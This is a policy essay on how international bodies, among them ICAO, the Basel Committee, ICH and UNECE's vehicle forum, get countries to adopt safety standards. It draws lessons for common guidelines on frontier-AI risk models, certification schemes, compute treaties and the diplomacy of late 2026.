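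The IAEA's advice can still work. In 2016 a visiting team told Japan to reform the way it inspected nuclear plants. Parliament changed the law the next year, and a new inspection system began in April 2020. A 2007 mission with much the same powers had achieved very little. Between the two missions, Japan had the Fukushima accident and gained a new regulator that wanted reform, so the later advice probably succeeded because it strengthened the position of people who already agreed with it.

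The agency's members have also declined to give the rules more force. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed amending the convention so that operators would have to bring existing plants closer to the safety goals for new ones. The United States and other countries opposed this. In February 2015 a conference dropped the amendment and issued a declaration with similar aims but no legal force.

The Basel Committee also publishes a grade for each member's rules. Teams from other member countries compare the rules with the committee's text and rate them on a four-step scale, from compliant to non-compliant. The committee agreed on Basel III, its response to the financial crisis, in 2010, and by 2015 all 27 member jurisdictions had the main capital rules in force. Several corrected gaps during their reviews, which improved their grades.

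In December 2014, reviewers for the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, rated the European Union's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. Among other things, the EU let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses than the committee's standards required. It kept this lower requirement and extended it in 2019. No major financial centre shut out European banks in response. A smaller country would have more reason to fear being shut out, since American law lets the Federal Reserve turn away a foreign bank that is inadequately supervised at home.

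### When other countries act on an audit

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, and its founding treaty of 1944 gives them a strong reason to meet its standards. Each state must recognise the certificates that other members issue for aircraft and crews, but only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited national regulators to see whether they have the laws, staff and procedures to do their job. A country's score is the share of audit questions on which it does well enough. Anyone can look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare it with its neighbours' scores.

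Nigeria is a success on this measure. Its score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The second visit was meant to confirm that Nigeria had corrected earlier faults, so it was more likely to raise the score than lower it. Still, a rise of 21 points in under three years means officials fixed many faults.

The world average has moved much less. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024* puts it at 68.67%, and ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* puts it at 69% for 2025. Countries do poorly at accident investigation, averaging only 56.05% in the earlier report. Regulators are also weak at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. Training inspectors takes a government years, far longer than copying a standard into its law.

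Other countries can restrict a country's airlines when an international audit finds problems with its regulator, as they did with Thailand. In 2015, ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had not properly checked the airlines it certified, and ICAO published a warning. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. That December the FAA, which rates foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, gave Thailand its lower rating, which bars a country's airlines from starting new routes to the United States. Thailand had already set up a new regulator by then. The new regulator made the country's international airlines apply for their certificates again, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The FAA did not restore the higher rating until April 2025, so even a government under pressure may take a long time to satisfy a demanding foreign regulator.

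ICAO's audits examine regulators, not aircraft designs. This limitation matters for AI because a regulator with excellent procedures can still approve a dangerous product. Foreign authorities began checking the Boeing 737 MAX more thoroughly themselves only after two of the planes had crashed.

### Guidelines that companies help to write

Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States founded ICH in 1990, and regulators from other countries have joined since. Experts from both sides draft guidelines on how to test medicines and show that they are safe. Only the regulators approve the final text, and each then adopts it at home.

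ICH's best-known success is a common format for applications to sell a drug. Companies used to rearrange the same evidence for each market. ICH agreed on the format in 2000, and the EU and Japan made it compulsory in July 2003. Regulators had few objections because they had helped to write it, but companies also wanted it badly because it saved them work in three large markets. It is hard to tell how much each of these reasons contributed to its adoption.

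ICH's 1996 guideline on running clinical trials caused problems because people followed it too faithfully. It became the norm far beyond the companies that had helped to draft it. University researchers had no part in the drafting, and many found that the guideline added too much paperwork to simple trials. In 2016, five research organisations and 119 researchers from 22 countries asked for a rewrite, which ICH finished in January 2025. If only the largest AI developers helped to write guidelines for risk models, smaller companies and outside researchers might have the same complaint.

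### One approval for many countries

Under a 1958 UNECE agreement, governments write common vehicle regulations and each country chooses which to apply. The central bargain, according to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), is that once one country has approved a headlamp or a braking system under a regulation, every other country that applies the regulation must treat it as meeting its own law. The paper contrasts this with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator looks for problems afterwards.

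The bargain has led governments to give up some of their own rules. The European Commission (2025) records that a 2009 law replaced more than 50 EU directives with UN regulations.

The UN agreement on vehicle regulations has been much less attractive elsewhere. RoadSafe's *Standard global vehicle safety regulations come closer* (2017) reported that many countries applied no UN vehicle regulations at all, and often had no minimum safety requirements either. A country that imports nearly all its cars gains little from having its own approvals accepted abroad. A 2017 revision of the agreement let countries apply older versions of the regulations, which are easier to meet.

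Mutual recognition can also spread a mistake. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests, and European approvals let it sell them across the EU. Independent road tests in the United States led to the fraud's exposure in 2015. A manufacturer can choose which national authority to approach, and that authority may want the work or hesitate to offend an important employer. The EU has since given the European Commission power to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

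### How a self-driving vehicle gets approved

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for an AI product. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that may ask a person to take over.

To get a vehicle approved, the manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with regular independent audits from inside and outside the company (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). This resembles the company governance certificate that Cihon and colleagues favour for AI, but the vehicle itself must also pass.

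The manufacturer writes a safety case for the vehicle. It describes the roads, speeds and weather in which the automated driving system may drive, identifies the hazards, and uses simulations, track tests and road tests to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the standard of comparison is a competent and careful human driver.

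The rules set no numerical limit on risk, and a limit on deaths would be hard to check before release. If human drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, an automated fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before its manufacturer could show, with 95% confidence, that the system was no worse. The manufacturer therefore has to base much of its argument on simulation, and must show that its simulations are credible.

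The national approval authority reviews the safety case and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles in use, store safety data and report serious events to the authorities.

Monitoring could make up for some of the uncertainty at approval, because near misses are much more common than deaths. In October, the European Commission presented research on a set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle ahead was a good warning sign. A system using only that distance would pick out the crash 88% of the time when shown one crash and one stretch of normal driving. Developers of general-purpose AI could look for similar warning signs, such as attacks that their safeguards only just stopped, though nobody yet knows how well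 these predict a disaster.

The vehicle rules are stricter on timing than the EU's rules for advanced AI models, since a manufacturer needs approval before it can sell, but they are no more precise about how much risk is too much. One authority might accept a safety case that another would reject, and the approval would count in both countries. A guidance document is supposed to make authorities more consistent, but the forum is not due to adopt it until March 2027. A British paper from September also found that some requirements in the regulation have no matching instructions for assessing them.

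The newest driving systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. Japan has pointed out that this makes it hard to find out why a vehicle did what it did. Experts will consider whether these systems need their own requirements in a second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* rightly describes the rules as a beginning rather than a final verdict on the technology.

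### The same rules under two treaties

The forum held two votes that day. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted unanimously for the rules in one. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the same requirements to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and lets each country decide what to do with the text.

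| | Rule | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, Britain and other parties to the 1958 agreement | UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force; expected in January 2027 |
| China | National standard GB 44721:2026 | Published; compulsory for new vehicle types from July 2027 and for all types from July 2028 |
| United States | No federal safety rule for automated driving | Regulator is updating voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027 |

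The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object to the first global regulation allowing fully autonomous vehicles. At least 13 of the 62 parties would have to object to block it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) wrongly gave the expected wait as about a month. Nobody can hold an approval under the regulation until the six months are over. After that, an approval will let a company sell a vehicle in the countries that apply the regulation, but national traffic law will still decide whether the vehicle may drive itself there.

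Inside Global Tech dates the drafting from 2019, seven years before the vote. The process was slow partly because existing rules assumed a human driver, and the forum also had to amend about 90 of them.

China moved quickly once the text was ready. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China's delegate told a meeting in January that the national rules would build on the draft and add more detail. It also reports that the final standard came out on 30 July, the same day as the UN notice.

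The United States has committed itself to much less. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, explains that parties to the 1998 agreement should start a process for adopting the rules at home, and explain in writing if they find they cannot. The law firm Sidley thought in March that the United States would almost certainly not write the text into its regulations. A safety case is neither specific nor objective, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be both.

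### Market access, grades or shared authorship?

Shared authorship explains the least. Governments help write the text in all five bodies, so it cannot be why some texts have more effect than others. Central banks and supervisors from EU countries sat on the committee whose rules the EU then departed from. American officials helped draft the driving rules and were proud of them, but there is still no American rule. Taking part seems to help countries agree on a text they can use. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), delegates from China, the United States and the carmakers all credit the "shared ownership" of the process.

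Grades are more useful because a willing government can use them to see what to fix, as Nigeria did, and other countries can use them to decide whom to distrust, as they did with Thailand. But the EU ignored a bad grade and faced almost no consequences.

The case for market access is stronger, though five bodies are a small sample. The two vehicle agreements also don't isolate its effect, because countries chose which one to join and American law would make the driving rules awkward to adopt under either. Market access may also explain why China made similar rules compulsory, even though it didn't get mutual recognition in return. Its carmakers want to sell abroad, and a vehicle built to similar rules at home should need fewer changes to win approval in Europe.

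Access to markets can persuade a country to adopt a rule, but it doesn't ensure that the country's regulator applies the rule well, which is why Volkswagen's cars could pass emissions tests in Europe. The incentive also works best on countries that need foreign customers more than those customers need them. Thailand, for example, gave in, but the EU did not. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which have huge domestic markets, so one small country's threat to keep their products out would have little effect.

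## Which international body could set guidelines for AI risk models?

No international body has yet written guidelines that would let a regulator compare two developers' risk models. The network of government AI institutes is probably the best candidate. It has the technical staff but cannot make anybody follow its guidelines. The formal standards bodies include both the United States and China, but they work slowly and have so far dealt mostly with how companies organise risk management rather than how they estimate risk.

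Countries could follow common guidelines for risk models and still set their own limits on acceptable risk. In the hacking example, a country with a limit of $100 million a year and another with a limit of $250 million could both accept the same risk model and its estimate of $180 million in added losses. The system would fail in the first country and pass in the second. The two countries would only need to agree on matters such as the scenarios, the baseline without AI and how the developer questions its experts.

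### Five candidates

| Body | Who decides | Pace | Developers' influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC | National standards bodies, one vote each | About three years for a standard | Strong, because company staff do much of the drafting |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | National standards bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Missed a 2025 deadline for AI standards | Strong, for the same reason |
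| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes, by agreement | Months for a joint test | Indirect, because most institutes need developers' consent to test models |
| OECD | 38 member governments, by consensus | A year or more | Moderate, through consultation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Months | Complete |

**ISO and the IEC**, its counterpart for electrical technology, have several standards on AI risk, listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have an AI management system that includes a risk assessment. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how a system affects people and society. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) points out that a company can be certified to 42001 but not to 42005.

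That certificate would show that a developer has a process for assessing risk, but not that its estimates are good. In the hacking example, the developer could hold the certificate whether its experts chose a success rate of 7% or 10%. ISO/IEC 23894 also builds on ISO 31000, whose definition of risk is a poor basis for protecting the public.

ISO's advantage is that its certificates are already recognised across borders. Through two networks, IAF and ILAC, national accreditation bodies accept one another's judgement that a certifier or laboratory is competent. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for extending these networks to AI. If ISO published a standard for risk models, countries could extend this system of mutual recognition rather than create a new one.

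**CEN and CENELEC** are writing standards for the EU's AI Act, including one on risk management for high-risk systems. Their delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties on those systems. They have no such standard yet for general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). A European standard would carry more legal weight than the Code of Practice, because the Act presumes that a developer complies if it follows an officially published standard. But Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of CEN and CENELEC's AI committee came from companies or consultancies, so some members would be writing the method regulators use to judge their employers.

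**The network of institutes** began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. At the launch, they agreed on six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency, comprehensiveness and reproducibility. A method would still have to explain how to achieve these aims. The institutes have since tested the same AI models together and compared their results, which is useful preparation for comparing whole risk models. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the institutes they surveyed, only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. That would be a serious weakness in a regulator, but it matters less for a body that only drafts guidelines.

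**The OECD**, a group of mostly rich democracies, has shown that a text without legal force can spread into binding law, since the Council of Europe's AI treaty uses its definition of an AI system. Since 2025 the OECD has also run a voluntary scheme in which developers report how they identify and assess risks. Each company describes its own method, so the reports don't make the estimates comparable. The OECD's proposed 29-criterion format for incident reports may be more useful, because risk modellers badly need consistent records of what has gone wrong.

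**The Frontier Model Forum**, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published reports on testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds. Its members know the systems best and could write a method quickly, but they would be writing the rules for their own assessment. Governments could let them help draft it but keep the final vote, as medicines regulators do.

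A sensible plan is for the network to draft the method and revise it often, with the forum as an adviser. ISO could then turn the stable parts, such as definitions and document formats, into a standard. Involving ISO would also give a vote to China, which was not among the network's founders.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A good guideline could still go unused. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an incentive for countries to adopt common rules. Governments would create an International AI Organization, which would work with national regulators on minimum standards and then certify countries that met them. It would not certify companies or AI systems.

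To earn a certificate, a country would have to put the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The closest model is ICAO's audits of aviation regulators. Trager and colleagues also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body that judges whether a country's system achieves 11 defined outcomes. Checking outcomes makes it harder for a government to pass with good laws that it doesn't apply.

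Members would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. In the strongest version, a country would have to adopt both bans to keep its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. Here punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to cooperate to avoid it. However, such an agreement would be harder to start, and it might collapse if one important market left.

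The proposal includes a sketch of what certified countries might require at home:

- A licence to develop and release any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold.
- A licence for companies that train models above a certain size, which would depend on their security and past compliance.
- A licence for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

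The developer or an outsider would assess the risks of each proposed model. Guidelines for risk models would apply to this assessment, because without them two countries could license the same system on the basis of very different assessments.

Countries without enough specialists could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, but would still impose any penalties themselves. Its board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology, and also include other countries and independent experts. The scheme would not cover military AI. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and let others join later.

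The import ban looks like the weakest part. A customs officer can inspect a headlamp but cannot see which AI system helped design it, and people can download some AI models without anything physical crossing a border. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

### An agency for chips and a treaty with a trigger

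Later proposals rely more on computing power, which is easier to count.

| Proposal | What the international body checks | What triggers closer scrutiny | What happens to those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Countries | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | They lose trade in AI products, and perhaps access to chips |
| Belfield, 2024 | Countries, and eventually data centres | Training with about 10²⁶ operations, rising over time | They cannot import advanced chips |
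| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Models, security and company governance | A computing threshold set by treaty | They may have to pause development |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to certify national AI regulation regimes. A separate agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would keep advanced chips from countries without a certificate. Chips are more practical to control than finished goods because so few companies make them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item under international nuclear export controls.

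Belfield's plan would also move risk assessment earlier. A developer might have to submit a safety case before starting a large training run, and might later need approval as well. The regulator could then influence the model while changes were still easy to make, but the risk estimate would have to be based on predicted capabilities because nobody could test the model yet.

Belfield's plan assumes that the most dangerous systems will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take 10²⁵ in 2026 and 10²⁴ in 2028. Withholding chips would then delay any particular danger by a few years but not prevent it permanently. Belfield accepts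 that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his plan.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty whose main duties would begin when a model crosses a computing threshold. Developers of these models would face audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Nearly all of the institutes lack this authority today.

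Countries would first have to agree on the threshold, and those in the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. The threshold would only determine which models to examine. To judge whether a risk was unacceptable, the institutes would also need a way to estimate it, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify that a system is safe. A common method of risk assessment would therefore be more urgent for a treaty of this kind than for the trade-based plans, under which national regulators decide.

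### Secrecy, rivalry and the pace of change

International inspectors could learn how a leading developer trains its models and pass this on, deliberately or not. Countries are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear know-how, which gives governments some reason to worry. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would inspect the companies, while the international organisation would examine the regulators. Standards can still reveal secrets, since a well-chosen computing threshold reflects how efficient the best algorithms have become. A government could recommend such a standard without explaining why, but a rival government might not trust the recommendation.

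Guidelines for risk models would avoid most of this problem. A rule about who chooses the experts, or how to combine their answers, reveals nothing about training an AI system. Detailed attack scenarios are more sensitive, so the guidelines could describe them in general terms while national regulators keep the details.

Rivalry between the United States and China is harder to overcome. Trager and colleagues note that the main nuclear powers all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but their interests in AI diverge more. They suggest starting with a smaller group and possibly keeping the organisation outside the United Nations. Without the United States, though, the group would control too little of the AI market to put much pressure on others. If it included the United States but not China, Beijing might see it as an extension of American export controls.

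Technical cooperation seems easier than a trade agreement. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also helped write the 2023 certification proposal. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from SaferAI, whose researchers built the cyberattack models. The report calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. It does not represent the position of the Chinese government or any other, but it suggests that Chinese and Western specialists could work on a shared method.

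The remaining difficulty is keeping standards up to date. Ho and colleagues doubt that an international organisation could do this, and some researchers want computing thresholds reviewed every couple of months. A treaty that needs ratification could not change that often, so governments could agree on the principles and let a technical body revise the details. Definitions of risk and rules against conflicts of interest should last for years, while lists of tests and the AI systems used for comparison might need updating several times a year.

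### Where diplomacy stands

Three initiatives appeared in November 2026, and none of them, as reported, includes a common method for assessing risk.

France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without an agreed method, two signatories could arrange outside tests and get results that nobody could compare.

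On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Given how long standards usually take, the framework is unlikely to include a finished method for modelling risks, but it could assign an existing body to write one.

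A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is the most promising place to raise common guidelines, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, and disclosures and checks are more useful if people can compare them. However, the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block a text it disliked.

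### Could national rules accept the same method?

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty "middle powers", meaning jurisdictions that matter for AI but have no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The researchers looked for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, and found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on all four. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

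Even the EU and South Korea, which have gone furthest, use different legal tests. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations creates only a presumption, which the developer can try to rebut. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore normally face the EU's extra duties but not Korea's. The EU's Code also names catastrophic scenarios, such as a biological weapon, which Korea's law does not.

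These differences affect who must assess an AI model and for which dangers, but two countries that both require an assessment can still accept the same method. A developer selling in both markets could write one risk model and mark which scenarios each regulator needs.

Existing rules also contain few methods for a common one to replace. Most of the provisions on testing name a type of test without defining what counts as a pass, and self-assessment is usual. A bigger obstacle is that fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the result to a named authority. A common method would do little for a regulator that never receives the risk model. Countries could require this reporting in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement.

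The study describes only legal texts, and what companies do can differ from them. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding rules on these subjects. Some countries could therefore adopt a common method through guidance alone.

### Spreading a format without a treaty

A developer that has signed the EU's Code must already write a Model Report for the AI Office. Another country could ask for the same document instead of designing its own. This would add little work for the developer and give that country's regulator the risk estimates and the reasoning behind them. If enough countries did this, the EU's format would become the common one without negotiation.

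Schwab and colleagues cite two opposing views on whether EU rules will spread in this way. One is that a company can sell the same AI model everywhere but give full documents only to Europeans, since writing a second, less detailed set is cheap. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would cost too much. Both could be right, since safeguards built for Europe may well reach users elsewhere while the risk estimates stay with EU regulators unless other governments ask for them.

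Governments can ask for a developer's risk model as customers, even where they have no power as regulators. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to show that their systems have passed certain checks, and to repeat the checks after a major update. A government could add the risk model to requirements like these, but it would need to keep the document confidential. Developers might refuse a small buyer, so several countries would do better to make the same request together.

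So far, other countries have mostly borrowed the AI Act's category of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. No other country in the study has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. The Code also lets developers choose their risk-modelling method, so copying its documents would spread a common format without making developers' risk estimates comparable. The AI Office could make the estimates easier to compare by publishing a recommended method and asking signatories to explain any departure from it.
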